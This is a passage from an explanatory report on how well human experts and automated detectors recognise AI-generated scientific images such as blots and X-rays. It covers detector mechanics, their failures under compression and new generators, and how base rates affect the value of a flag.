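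All 24 readers had PhDs and more than five years of experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. They were active peer reviewers who knew these types of image well. To imitate ordinary peer review, the team gave them no forensic training or practice images.

The reviewers' mean accuracy was 50.5%. Sensitivity was 38.5% and specificity 61.5%, so they were just as likely to call an authentic image fake as an AI-edited one, and labelling images at random could give the same result. Reviewers varied much more in sensitivity (standard deviation 18.9 percentage points) than in accuracy (6.9 points). Those who caught more fakes mostly did so by calling more images fake overall, including real ones.

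Luo and colleagues ran the same images through three commercial detectors built mainly for general pictures. AI or Not had an AUC of 0.790, Is It AI 0.733 and Illuminarty 0.485. The average of the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, a roughly comparable measure, was 0.50. Two of the detectors therefore distinguished fake from authentic images better than the reviewers did, but even the best one rated the authentic image as more likely to be fake in about a fifth of all possible pairs of one authentic and one fake image.

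### X-rays before and after a warning

Unlike participants in a detection test, peer reviewers don't normally look for generated images. A study in the journal *Radiology* by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues measured how much a warning helps experts recognise such images. It tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

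In the first phase, the radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave a diagnosis for each. Half the X-rays were real, and the chatbot model GPT-4o had generated the rest. According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, the researchers then asked, "Did you notice anything unusual about these images?" Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some images were AI-generated.

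The 41% is the share of radiologists who gave this answer. A radiologist could have given it after noticing just a few odd pictures, so it doesn't measure how many of the fakes they caught. The other ten had examined 77 fakes closely enough to make diagnoses without recognising them as fake. The question may also have prompted some of the seven to think of AI, so fewer might have mentioned it without being asked.

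Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, their mean accuracy on these X-rays was 75% (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%), according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, and the scores of four language models given the same task had a similarly wide range. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays, the radiologists' mean accuracy was 70%.

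The fakes tended to look too tidy. Bones were too smooth, spines too straight, lungs too symmetrical and fractures too clean.

GPT-4o was already an old image generator when the results came out in March 2026. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists on images from newer OpenAI and Google models. The radiologists recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a healthy person's X-ray. This supports Zhu and colleagues' expectation that images mixing real and generated content would be harder to detect. A forger with access to suitable real images, which most researchers have, can use this method to escape detection more easily.

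### Suspicion and skill

A reader can reach the same accuracy by being too trusting or too suspicious, so it helps to compare how often each group called fake and authentic images fake:

| Readers and images | Fakes called fake | Authentic images called fake | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students familiar with tissue images | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| Students unfamiliar with tissue images | 55% | 46% | 9 |
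| 4 radiologists, chest X-rays | 45.0% | 7.6% | 37 |
| 10 haematologists, blood cells | 55.8% | 51.1% | 5 |
| 24 researchers, blots and tumours | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Neuroradiologist 1, brain scans | 17% | 20% | −3 |
| Neuroradiologist 2, brain scans | 20% | 16% | 4 |

Readers who can't tell real images from generated ones have about the same percentage in both columns, however suspicious they are. The blood-cell figures come from *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025), which trained a diffusion model on 32,619 images. The haematologists in that study called more than half of all the images fake, while the two neuroradiologists in *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* called most of the scans real. Both groups were close to chance, but an editor who relied on the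 haematologists would have to investigate half of all honest authors.

The four radiologists identified fewer than half of the fakes but rarely mistook a real image for a fake. This may be more useful to a journal than the students' more balanced performance, because real images greatly outnumber fakes in most journals.

### When fakes are rare

Most of these tests used equal numbers of real and fake images, but in the study by Wang and colleagues 80% were fake. Calling every image fake would have given 80% correct answers there, while the radiologists got 54.5%. Of the images they called fake, 96% were fake (the positive predictive value). Among 10,000 images including only 100 fakes, the same radiologists would flag 45 fakes and about 750 authentic images, so only about 6% of the flagged images would be fake.

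That calculation assumes that people behave the same way when fakes are rare, which is unlikely. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

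The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare, and that most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. Judging whether an image is authentic is a different task from looking for a tumour, but a reviewer who has never come across a generated blot will probably let more of them pass than they would in a test, and will probably also accuse fewer honest authors.

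### Discarded failures and missing context

Luo and colleagues kept only the successful forgeries, so the reviewers' near-chance score doesn't apply to everything ChatGPT produces. The reviewers would probably have caught some of the failed attempts. But a forger can discard failures too, and five to ten attempts take much less time than running a blot, so the selection fairly reflects what a careful forger would do.

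Having few readers weakens some studies more than others. Results from two neuroradiologists reveal little about neuroradiologists in general. Luo's result rests on 24 people, but they judged overlapping sets of images from only 16 papers, so their answers are not independent. Luo and colleagues advise against extending their findings beyond blots and tumour photographs. The evidence that experts can miss good fakes is strong because it recurs with different images, readers and generators, but it does not establish a single detection rate for scientific images.

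The participants also had to judge each image without the rest of the paper. Wang and colleagues tested whether a comparison would help. They showed each radiologist the edited X-rays that he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and asked which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly in 79.1% of the pairs with an OpenAI image and 84.4% of those with a Google image, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing that exactly one image in each pair was fake made the task easier, but the result means that there were visible differences between the images in these pairs.

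Reviewers rarely have a matching authentic image to compare with a figure, but they can check the figure against the rest of the paper. For example, a blot with a reversed trend might contradict the graph beside it, unless the forger changed the graph too. Hartung and colleagues also note that many papers combine several techniques, so the person reviewing a tissue image may not be an expert in tissue. Readers in these experiments saw neither a full paper nor the raw data, so the results can't show how much either would help them recognise generated images.

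### Subject knowledge and forensic training

Some familiarity with the subject helps, as the 15-point gap between Hartung's two groups shows, but further professional experience seems to add little. Tordjman's team found no correlation between radiologists' accuracy and their years in practice, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than others. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists classified 61.2% of colonoscopy images correctly, with no significant difference by level of training. They easily spotted the fakes from one type of GAN, which had obvious flaws, but struggled with those from diffusion models.

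Subject knowledge is most useful for recognising generated images when the generator gets the biology wrong. Specialists learn to interpret what an image shows, which a good fake gets right. The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and generated X-rays, according to JUCM. Deltadahl's haematologists named the intended cell type for 98.6% of the generated cells but did not recognise that the cells were generated.

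Forensic training teaches people to look for traces left by the image generator. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts on everyday photographs. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk on signs such as waxy textures, malformed objects and impossible shadows, and then judged 40 more. One group saw the two sets in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

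Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). Most of the gain came from recognising real photographs, where the analysts improved by 14.2 points. Their gain of about 4 points on fakes could have been chance. Earlier training programmes, by contrast, had often made people more suspicious of real images. The talk included real photographs with compression and focus flaws to teach the analysts that a flaw alone does not mean AI made the picture.

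Analysts without forensic experience started at 62.7% and gained 9.2 points, while those with more than a year of it started at 73.9% and gained 2.0 points. These groups had only about ten members each, so the difference is uncertain. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* found that brief training with feedback helped people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces about as much as it helped ordinary people.

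These results may not carry over to scientific images. Almost anyone can spot a floating chair once they know to look for such errors, but only someone who knows mouse kidneys can tell that one has the wrong structure. A reviewer would probably need both kinds of knowledge, and would have to update the forensic kind regularly as generators improve. Even with a similar gain of 9 points, Luo's reviewers would still misjudge four images in ten.

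## How detectors of generated images work and where they fail

A generated blot can fool a specialist and still contain statistical traces of the model that made it. Detectors turn these traces into a score. Some measure specific traces that engineers understand, while others learn from examples how real and generated images differ. Most are accurate on images from generators that their developers had examples from, but far less accurate on images from other generators.

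### The noise residual

An image's content, such as bands or cells, varies much more than the traces do, which makes the traces harder to detect. Many detectors therefore subtract a smoothed or denoised copy of the image from the original and examine the difference, called the noise residual. In *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, Mandelli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) subtracted from each pixel the average of the pixels above, below, left and right of it.

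A background pixel with a brightness of 200 and neighbours of 198, 203, 199 and 204 has a residual of −1, which is its value minus the neighbours' average of 201. A pixel of 62 inside a dark band, with neighbours of 61, 60, 65 and 58, has a residual of +1. The two pixels differ by 138 brightness levels in the image but by only 2 in the residual.

In a photograph, much of the residual is random noise from the camera. In a generated image, the residual comes from the calculations that produced the pixels, which can leave regular patterns. In *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution*, Cardenuto, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) compared seven ways of extracting the residual. For some detectors, the choice changed the balanced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated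 ones, so guessing gives 50%.

### Repeating patterns from upsampling

A generator usually starts with a small grid of numbers and enlarges it, often in several steps, to the size of the finished picture, a process called upsampling. In one common method, the network multiplies each number in the grid by a set of weights, spreads the results over neighbouring pixels and adds them up where they overlap.

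Suppose a network is enlarging one row of a smooth background, so every number in the small grid is 100. The network has three weights and moves two pixels to the right for each new number, as in the GANs Pix2pix and CycleGAN. Each group of three pixels overlaps the next by one, so every second pixel receives two contributions and the pixels in between receive one. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, every pixel would still be 100. If training leaves the weights at 0.51, 1 and 0.51, the pixels alternate between 102 and 100 and the background is no longer smooth.

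Nobody would see this ripple. But subtracting the average of each pixel's two neighbours gives a residual of +2, −2, +2, −2. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly the residual contains waves of each frequency. For the fastest wave, which alternates from pixel to pixel, the calculation amounts to reversing the sign of every second value and adding up the results:

| | Residual of eight pixels | Total after reversing every second sign |
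|---|---|---|
| Ripple from upsampling | +2, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2, +2, −2 | 16 |
| Random noise | +2, −1, −2, 0, +1, +2, −1, 0 | −1 |

The ripple adds up, while the random values mostly cancel out. Over 1,000 pixels, the ripple would total 2,000, but random noise of this size would typically reach only about 40. A regular pattern can therefore produce a clear peak in the Fourier spectrum even if noise hides it everywhere in the image.

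In two dimensions, the ripple becomes a faint checkerboard. Developers can avoid the uneven overlap by enlarging the grid before applying the weights. The program still calculates neighbouring pixels from the same few numbers, however, and Cardenuto and colleagues note that periodic traces may remain.

The bands of a blot also contribute to its spectrum and can obscure the peaks. To reduce this problem, Cardenuto's team cut each residual into patches and averaged the patches' spectra. The ripple has the same frequency in every patch, but the bands differ between patches, so averaging makes the peaks clearer.

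A peak does not prove that a model made the image. Any program that enlarges a photograph also calculates new pixels from neighbouring ones, so an honest author who enlarges a small blot to fit a figure may leave peaks too. Some of these detection methods began as ways to find resized photographs.

### Texture and learned features

Mandelli's team also measured the texture of the residual. A program counts how often each combination of brightness values occurs in pairs of pixels a fixed distance apart, then summarises the counts. One summary, contrast, is the average squared difference between the two pixels in a pair. Another, homogeneity, is the average of 1/(1 + difference²), which is highest when the pixels match. Four pairs with differences of 0, 1, 0 and 2 have a contrast of 1.25 and a homogeneity of 0.675. The team used four distances, two directions and five kinds of summary, which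 gave 40 numbers for each image.

In detectors that use learned features, training determines what to measure. Developers give a neural network many images labelled "real" or "generated" and adjust it until its scores separate the two groups. Another method needs less training. Developers take a network already trained on a huge collection of pictures, such as CLIP, and train only a simple classifier on its embeddings.

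Learned features can capture differences between real and generated images that no engineer has thought of, but some of these differences may be accidental, for example if all the real images in the training set came from compressed files and the generated ones did not. It is hard to tell which kind a network relies on. Cardenuto and colleagues consider this a serious drawback when a result could lead to a false accusation, and argue that a detector for blots should explain its decision clearly.

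An investigator may have no examples from the generator that a forger used. A one-class detector doesn't need them, because it is trained only on real images and flags whatever differs from them. However, it may also flag real images of a kind missing from its training data.

### Early tests on blots

Mandelli and colleagues cut 284 real blots into 14,200 patches and made 24,000 fake ones with three GANs and a diffusion model. They assumed that the investigator had no generated blots to learn from. One of their detectors was a neural network trained on real and GAN-made pictures of other subjects, with no blots at all. The other was a one-class detector that used the texture measurements and had trained only on real blots. These are the AUCs that Mandelli and colleagues report for untouched images and for images saved as JPEGs at a quality of 80 out of 100:

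| Generator | Neural network, untouched | Neural network, JPEG | One-class detector, untouched | One-class detector, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | 0.959 | 0.687 | 0.903 | 0.563 |
| CycleGAN | 0.921 | 0.512 | 0.955 | 0.778 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.915 | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.839 |
| Diffusion model | 0.949 | 0.564 | 0.999 | 0.941 |

The results on untouched images were encouraging, since neither detector had been trained on generated blots. On compressed images, the neural network performed close to chance for two of the four generators. The one-class detector held up better, but its figures are optimistic. Each is the best result from 40 texture measurements, chosen separately for each generator, and an investigator who doesn't know which generator made an image wouldn't know which measurement to rely on.

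Two years later, Cardenuto's team used blots from the same four generators. When the detector had examples from all four and of real blots, it identified an image's source from patch-averaged spectra with a balanced accuracy of 99.6%.

The team then made the task more realistic by training only on real blots. The real blots for training and testing also came from different sources, one set from published papers and the other from raw files in the online repository Figshare. The best balanced accuracy fell to 86.5%, or about one error in seven. This is an upper limit, because the team chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test images.

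Cardenuto and colleagues hope that identifying the generator behind an image will help investigators track paper mills. This could work if a mill trains its own generator. If the mill uses a popular chatbot, the traces in its images would link its papers to those of every other customer.

### Scientific figures from newer generators

The generators in those tests were already old when Hu and colleagues published *SciFigDetect* in April 2026. Their collection contains 72,965 real figures from papers and 150,807 figures made with Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. They first ran nine existing detectors on it without training them on scientific figures:

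| Detector | Real figures called real | Generated figures called generated |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 88.69% | 15.26% |
| NPR | 94.92% | 13.24% |
| LGrad | 98.89% | 8.48% |
| UniFD | 89.00% | 7.80% |
| FreqNet | 98.19% | 2.76% |
| CNNSpot | 99.60% | 2.74% |
| FatFormer | 96.42% | 1.25% |
| Effort | 100.00% | 0.95% |
| PatchFor | 99.94% | 0.16% |

Most of the detectors have high specificity (first column) only because they labeled nearly every image as real. AIDE detected the most fakes, 15% of them, but also flagged 11% of the real figures.

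All the detectors used a fixed threshold of 0.5. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the detectors also did not rank generated figures reliably above real ones. The best average precision (the positive predictive value averaged over many thresholds) was 76.5%. If Hu's team calculated it over the whole collection, a random ranking would score about 67%, because two-thirds of the figures are generated.

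The team resized the generated figures to match the real ones and simplified the colours of diagrams, so that detectors couldn't rely on superficial differences. These steps may also have made detection harder by erasing traces of the generator. But forgers and journals resize figures too, so a detector that fails on resized images would be of limited use in publishing.

The collection is more informative about diagrams and charts than about laboratory photographs. Nearly two-thirds of the diagrams that Hu and colleagues sorted by topic come from AI research, such as machine learning and computer vision. A real diagram made in drawing software has no camera noise, so a detector can't use missing noise as a sign that a diagram was generated.

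### Why a new generator requires retraining

Hu and colleagues then trained the nine detectors on scientific figures from one generator and tested them on both. The table shows the average share of generated figures that they caught:

| Training figures | Nano Banana figures caught | GPT figures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT | 26.1% | 87.5% |

Trained detectors worked mostly on images from the generator in their training set. The traces a generator leaves depend on technical choices, such as how its network enlarges its grid and how its decoder turns numbers into pixels. If one generator leaves a pattern that repeats every two pixels and another leaves one that repeats every four, a detector trained on the first may fail to detect images from the second.

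The detector NPR seemed to be an exception, but much of its apparent success came from flagging more figures of every kind. After training on Nano Banana figures, it caught 87.7% of the GPT figures but also flagged 34.2% of the real ones. Effort, another detector trained on the same figures, flagged only 0.3% of the real ones but caught just 28.4% of the GPT figures.

When the team trained the detectors on figures from both generators, Effort did best. It correctly classified 98.3% of the real figures, 95.8% of the GPT figures and 92.6% of the Nano Banana figures, for an average of 95.58%. Before this training, it had caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. But the team did not test it on a third generator, and the results in the table suggest it could do much worse on one.

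New generators also come out often. ChatGPT Images 2.5 came out only about five months after version 2.0. For each new generator, detector developers need to collect thousands of new images, retrain and test again, while forgers can switch to it as soon as it is released.

A forger who has access to the detector can also test images before submitting them. The jointly trained version of Effort missed about one in 14 Nano Banana figures. If each new image had the same chance of being missed, the forger would need about 14 attempts on average.

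### What compression and resizing remove

Even a detector trained on images from the generator that made a figure may fail on the published version, because authors and journals compress and resize images. JPEG represents each 8-by-8-pixel square as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are generally larger for fine waves, which people barely notice.

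Suppose the ripple of 102 and 100 runs through every row of a square. Its strength in JPEG's units is about 7. At a quality of 80, a typical program rounds this to the nearest multiple of 24, which is zero, so the ripple disappears. At a quality of 95, the program rounds to the nearest multiple of 6, so this ripple would survive but weaker traces would not. Shrinking the image can also remove the ripple. If a program halves the row by averaging each pair of pixels, 102, 100, 102, 100 becomes 101, 101.

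In Hu's test, the average accuracy of the detector Effort fell from 95.58% to 71.60% after very light JPEG compression (quality 95). Much heavier compression, at quality 30, lowered it only slightly further, to 71.02%.

When the team added random noise to the figures, Effort probably labeled almost all of them as generated. It scored between 66.7% and 66.8%, and labeling every figure as generated would score 66.7%, because the average gives equal weight to real, Nano Banana and GPT figures. If so, a journal that used Effort on noisy images would suspect nearly all its authors.

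Effort was the best detector on clean figures, slightly ahead of NPR, but NPR was the best on compressed ones. NPR's score fell from 93.96% on clean figures to 87.38% at a compression quality of 95 and 75.94% at a quality of 30. Journals would learn more from testing detectors on figures from their own PDFs than from developers' results on original files.

Damage to an image can reverse a detector's judgement. Mandelli's team halved the size of their blots and then enlarged them again. The neural network's AUC on images from the diffusion model dropped to 0.201, so in about 80% of pairs of one real and one generated blot, it rated the real one as more likely to be fake. The one-class detector still had an AUC of 0.977 on the same images, so some texture differences survive resizing that destroys other traces.

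Hu and colleagues did not train on compressed images in this experiment. Including them can teach a detector to ignore marks left by compression, but it can't restore traces that compression has removed. Training on compressed blots made little difference to Mandelli's one-class detector, whose AUC for Pix2pix images at a quality of 80 was 0.565 with such training and 0.563 without it.

### Why blots mislead detectors

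A detector trained on photographs of faces and landscapes may mistake the smooth backgrounds and blurred edges of authentic blots for signs of generation. Shao and colleagues argue that investigators should instead look for patterns that a real blotting experiment could not produce. Recognizing such patterns requires knowledge of blots, which a detector cannot learn from everyday photographs.

In September 2026, Shao's team published a test of six general detectors on blots from GAN-Blot, their own generator. The 360 "inspected" fakes are images that the team had checked for visual plausibility, and another 1,640 were chosen at random. The real blots included 151 cropped images from a laboratory and 1,654 from papers. The table gives the share of each group that the detectors flagged as generated:

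| Detector | Inspected fakes | Random fakes | Real, from a laboratory | Real, from papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 18.89% | 18.05% | 34.44% | 28.54% |
| RINE | 11.39% | 30.79% | 0% | 10.70% |
| UniFD | 0.83% | 25.30% | 6.62% | 22.07% |
| FatFormer | 0% | 0.98% | 0% | 0% |
| NPR | 0% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |
| LNCLIP-DF | 0% | 0.30% | 0% | 0.06% |

Each detector caught less than a fifth of the inspected fakes, and Effort flagged real blots more often than fake ones. RINE and UniFD caught many more of the random fakes than of the inspected ones. A forger who keeps only the images that look good may therefore evade some detectors more often, even without testing the images on those detectors.

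Authors may have altered some of the real blots from papers by conventional means, since these blots came from articles that journals had retracted or readers had questioned. The laboratory blots don't have this problem, and Effort's false alarm rate was even higher on them.

Detectors designed for blots did no better. Shao and colleagues ran the code published by Cardenuto's team in all 120 combinations of residual filter, measurement and classifier. The median balanced accuracy was 49.51%, and only four combinations exceeded 60%. The same approach had reached 86.5% on images from the older generators in 2024. A second blot detector, a neural network, separated real from fake images in its developers' own collection but scored the GAN-Blot images about the same as real ones.

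The team also submitted a small sample of GAN-Blot images to Proofig and Imagetwin, the programs that publishers use to screen figures. Neither flagged any of them as AI-generated. The programs can therefore miss such images, but the sample was too small to estimate how often. But two of the commercial detectors that Luo and colleagues tested on other fakes did better than chance.

People had trouble with the GAN-Blot images too. Shao's team showed 75 of them to two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher who had served on committees investigating suspected image fraud. The three experts failed to identify 81.3% of the images as synthetic. Nine image-processing engineers with no expertise in blots missed 88.2%.

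The experts judged only 56% of these images to be realistic in both the bands and the background, so they must have passed some images in which they had found something wrong.

Shao and colleagues report no results for real blots in this experiment, so it is unknown how often the experts would have mistaken a real blot for a fake. The experts missed only 10% of the blots from CycleGAN and none of those from InstructPix2Pix, so they were not simply calling every image real. There were only three of them, too few to represent experts in general.

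Whether the engineers or the experts missed more fakes depended on how the images were generated. The engineers missed 47.5% of the fakes made with ControlNet, a method for steering diffusion models, while the experts missed only 9.6%, probably because the engineers did not recognise impossible band patterns. The engineers did better on blots from another GAN, missing 57% to the experts' 74%, probably because they were more familiar with the flaws GANs leave.

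### The same detector, opposite errors

Effort flagged none of the real figures in Hu's first test but about a third of the real blots from the laboratory. In *AEGIS*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with AIDE. Their collection has 1,795 real images from papers and 8,210 that 25 generators made or edited, including charts, micrographs, stained tissue and medical scans.

AIDE was the most accurate of the nine specialised detectors, labelling 79.54% of the images correctly. But labelling every image as forged would have been more accurate, because 82.1% of the collection is forged. AIDE's score on a measure that weights real and forged images equally implies that it labelled almost all the real ones as forged. In Hu's test, however, it had correctly identified 88.69% of the real figures.

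The two collections differ in their subjects, generators and file preparation, so the results don't show what caused the reversal. An editor who saw the scores from only one collection would have badly misjudged how the detector behaves on the other. A journal would need to test a detector on authentic figures of the kinds it publishes before relying on any threshold.

Zhang and colleagues also found that local edits were harder to detect than wholly generated images. When specialised detectors marked the edited regions, the best one's markings overlapped the true regions by only 30%, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered together. Blurring, compression and resizing sharply reduced the accuracy of specialised detectors. General-purpose AI models that can read images were more stable, probably because they rely less on fine pixel patterns and more on visible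 mistakes such as garbled text.

### Newer detectors

Some recent detectors work much better across a variety of generators. *SlopeGuard* (November 2026) describes one that uses the slope of an image's Fourier spectrum, which is how quickly the waves that make up the image weaken from coarse detail to fine. It had a mean accuracy of 97.5% in a test with 17 generators and exceeded 90% on 16 of them. Three other recent methods scored 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points lower.

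*SlopeGuard* makes real progress on the problem of unfamiliar generators, but its accuracy on general pictures is weak evidence of how it would do on blots. General detectors have often done badly on scientific figures. A spectrum's slope also depends on the subject, since a blot with a smooth background has less fine detail than a photograph of a forest.

The stronger evidence so far is for training detectors on scientific images. Effort missed nearly all generated figures before such training and caught most of them afterwards. Nandi and Natarajan also trained their detector, Integscan, on edited biomedical images. They made the generated edits with Stable Diffusion, Pix2pix and CycleGAN, which are all older than the tools that now edit a blot from a typed request. Integscan may therefore recognise edits made with those three but miss edits made with newer tools.

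A more demanding test would use blots and micrographs compressed as they are in journals, and fakes made by a generator released after the detector was trained. High sensitivity and specificity on such a test would be good evidence that a detector can keep up with forgers.

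## What a detector's result proves, and what raw data adds

Even a detector that did well on such a test could be wrong about most of the images it flags if only a small share of the images a journal checks are fake (low prevalence).

### From error rates to the value of a flag

Suppose a journal checks N images and a share p of them is fake. The detector correctly flags N × p × sensitivity fakes and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) authentic images. Dividing the flagged fakes by all the flagged images gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

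PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, applied this formula to three free online detectors. The test used 48 blots that Gosselin generated with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real ones from papers published in 2015, before generators could have made them. Gosselin cropped every blot to four lanes and counted it as flagged if the detector's score exceeded 50%. The last three columns apply the formula to the results:

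| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV if 50% are fake | PPV if 10% are fake | PPV if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.83% | 54.17% | 68% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Hive Moderation | 18.75% | 87.50% | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Illuminarty | 70.83% | 41.67% | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |

The detector Is It AI? caught nearly all the fakes. But if a journal ran it on 10,000 blots, 100 of them fake, it would flag 96 fakes and about 4,537 authentic blots. A flagged blot would have about a 1 in 48 chance of being fake, compared with 1 in 100 for a blot picked at random.

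Forty-eight authentic blots are too few to measure specificity precisely. The true specificity of Is It AI? could plausibly be as high as 67%, but even then its PPV would be below 3% at a prevalence of 1%.

A clean result can be just as uninformative. At the same 1% prevalence, a blot that Hive Moderation did not flag would still have a 0.93% chance of being fake.

The percentage a detector displays is not the PPV either. Illuminarty gave half of the authentic blots a score above 81%. An editor who read such a score as the probability of fraud would suspect many innocent authors.

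The scores also depended on how Gosselin cropped the blots. Cropping them to two lanes lowered the sensitivity of Is It AI? to 58% and raised its specificity to 92%. Its AUC stayed at 0.90, so it ranked fakes above authentic blots about as well as before, but nearly all its scores were lower. A threshold that suits one way of cropping may therefore be wrong for another.

### Twenty images in one paper

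Editors judge whole papers, which can contain many images. A detector with a specificity of 99% wrongly flags 1% of authentic images. If its errors are independent, it wrongly flags at least one image in about 18% of honest papers with 20 images (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Keeping this share to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.95%.

In practice the detector's errors are probably not independent, because images in one paper often come from the same camera and go through the same compression. A smooth background that misleads the detector on one blot may mislead it on every blot in the paper. The detector would then flag fewer than 18% of honest papers, but it would flag many blots in some of them. An editor should not treat ten flagged blots from one laboratory as ten separate pieces of evidence.

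### Proofig's published rates

The company Proofig reports far better figures for its commercial detector. According to Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection*, the program catches 97.68% of generated blots and wrongly flags 0.0020% of real ones. For microscopy images the rates are 95.41% and 0.0093%.

At a prevalence of 1%, the rates for blots would give a PPV of 99.8%. Only about 4 in 10,000 honest papers with 20 blots would receive a false flag. If a journal could count on these rates, the base-rate problem would nearly disappear.

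The false positive rate comes from about five errors in 250,000 real blots, a large enough sample to measure the rate precisely for similar blots. But Proofig does not describe how it chose or prepared the real blots, how many fakes it tested or which generators made them. The 97.68% is therefore an average over an unknown mix of generators, and a forger may use one that wasn't included. Proofig earlier reported 98% accuracy and 0.02% false positives for microscopy. The difference between the microscopy and blot results could reflect a stricter threshold, harder fakes or a different collection of real images.

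Proofig flagged none of the GAN-Blot images in the small sample that Shao's team submitted. Bik told Times Higher Education that Proofig and Imagetwin don't always detect generated images and may flag low-contrast images from older papers that are probably real.

Missed fakes and false flags would affect a journal differently. If the program caught only 20% of the fakes from a new generator but kept its false positive rate, the PPV at a prevalence of 1% would still be 99%. Editors could trust the flags but would miss most of the fakes. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of a journal's low-contrast or compressed blots, the PPV would fall to about 50%, even with the published sensitivity.

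A journal can limit false alarms by calibrating a detector on its own authentic images. Suppose the detector has scored 999 authentic blots, and four of them scored at least as high as a newly submitted blot. The conformal p-value measures how unusual the new blot's score is, and here it equals (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. If the journal flags only blots with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it will wrongly flag about 1% of new authentic blots, as long as they resemble the ones in the calibration set.

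But *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a paper on generated chest X-rays, points out that such a value measures only how atypical a score is. It does not establish whether an instrument recorded the image.

### When "AI-generated" is the wrong question

Even a perfect detector of AI images would not be a fraud detector, because an image can involve AI without misleading anyone, and the reverse:

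| Image in a paper | Did AI make or change it? | Does it mislead readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical abstract from a generator, disclosed | Yes | Not if it is accurate |
| Micrograph with noise removed by AI, disclosed | Yes | Only if the processing changed the result |
| Blot with an inconvenient band erased by hand | No | Yes |
| Unedited photograph of the wrong mice | No | Yes |
| Generated photograph of tumours, presented as data | Yes | Yes |

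In the second case, an editor needs to know what the processing changed, rather than whether the image is AI-generated. The editor can find the changes by comparing the image with the unprocessed file.

Gu told Times Higher Education that a detector can't establish who made an image, what they intended, whether the science is valid, or whether using AI broke a rule. Gu instead recommends verifying where an image came from.

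### A flag as a reason to ask

A flag with a PPV of 2% or 19% falls far short of the US standard of proof for misconduct, and even a correct flag does not show that anyone acted recklessly or worse. Luo and colleagues concluded that none of the three commercial detectors they tested had a threshold suitable for routine use, and warned that false positives could lead to unnecessary investigations. Proofig tells users to treat a flag as a reason to look closer and to check the image against the raw data.

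Asking for the original file is a proportionate response because it does little harm compared with making an accusation. An author who has the file can often settle the matter by sending it.

Gosselin suggests running detectors only on papers that people already find suspicious, much as doctors reserve some tests for patients with symptoms. This raises the prevalence of fakes among the images tested. If 20% of the images in the suspicious papers were fake, the PPV of Is It AI? would rise from about 2% to 34%. The PPV of a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would rise from 48% to 96%.

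The gain depends on how editors choose the papers. Advertisements from a paper mill or a shared error in a reagent sequence would be good grounds for suspicion. Gosselin also mentions research fields known for publishing generated images, but an editor who chose papers by field would subject more of the honest researchers in those fields to a fallible test.

Editors also need to ask for original data early. One editor told the consultant Phill Jones that original images are very hard to track down after readers raise concerns, which may be years after publication. For this reason, Hartung and colleagues recommend that journals require original data before publication.

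### Uncropped blots and instrument files

In *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a report for the publishers' association STM, Jones (2024) distinguishes between an image's authenticity and its integrity, either of which an investigator may want to verify. Authenticity means that the image came from a particular instrument, and integrity means that nobody has changed it without declaring the change.

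An uncropped blot mainly helps an editor check the integrity of the published image. The editor can find the published strip on the full membrane, check whether the bands match and see what the author cropped out. Nature Portfolio journals require unprocessed images of gels and blots for life science papers, according to a flyer from Cytiva, a laboratory equipment maker, for its *Image integrity checker* program.

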